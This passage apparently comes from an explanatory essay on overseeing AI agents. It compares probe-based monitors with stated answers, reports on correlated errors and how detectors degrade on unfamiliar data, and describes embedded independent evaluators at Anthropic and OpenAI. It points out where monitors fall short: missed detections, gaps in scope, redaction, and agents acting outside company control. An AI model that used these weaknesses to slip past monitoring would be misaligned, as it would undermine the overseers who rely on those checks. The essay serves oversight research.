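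Gorbett and colleagues compared probes, which read a model's internal activity, with models' stated answers. After they adjusted for each method's tendency to accept claims, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of stated answers. The improvement came almost entirely from the probes' better accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the stated answers, so using probes did not make the two checks more independent.

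They also trained a detector to pick out the claims that both probes had wrongly accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on but only about 0.65 on unfamiliar datasets. A monitor that relies on probes could also become less accurate when an agent starts a new kind of work. A developer can retrain the probes, but someone must first collect examples of what they should detect.

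### Who runs the monitor

Usually only the company that owns a model can access its internal activity, which is one reason developers mostly check their own models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks.

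The data from Kim and colleagues suggest that buying the monitor from a competitor would reduce shared errors only modestly. The stronger argument for involving outsiders is that a company that finds its monitor inadequate may have to delay a product or slow its research, so it has a reason not to examine the monitor closely.

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims about its monitoring. One claim is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents. Another is that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and a third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Coverage is probably the easiest of these to check, since an evaluator can compare a list of agents with a list of monitors. Detection is much harder to establish, because a month without alarms could mean that nothing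 happened or that the monitor missed it.

The two largest American AI developers began such arrangements in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

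OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Redaction is reasonable for trade secrets and security details, but readers can't easily judge whether a company has removed only those. A weakness could also fall outside every assessor's agreed scope. The assessors have interests of their own, too. Goodfire, for example, sells tools for inspecting AI models and may be inclined to recommend the kind of monitoring it knows best.

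The evaluators check the monitoring system, while the developer's own models still review the agents' individual actions. The evaluators' access matters most for tests that outsiders can't run, such as measuring how often the monitor misses mistakes made by the company's own agents. If it misses too many, the evaluators can say so publicly, subject to redaction. By contrast, the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison report to a regulator that can order a bank to change, and Britain's nuclear regulator could refuse to approve the EPR.
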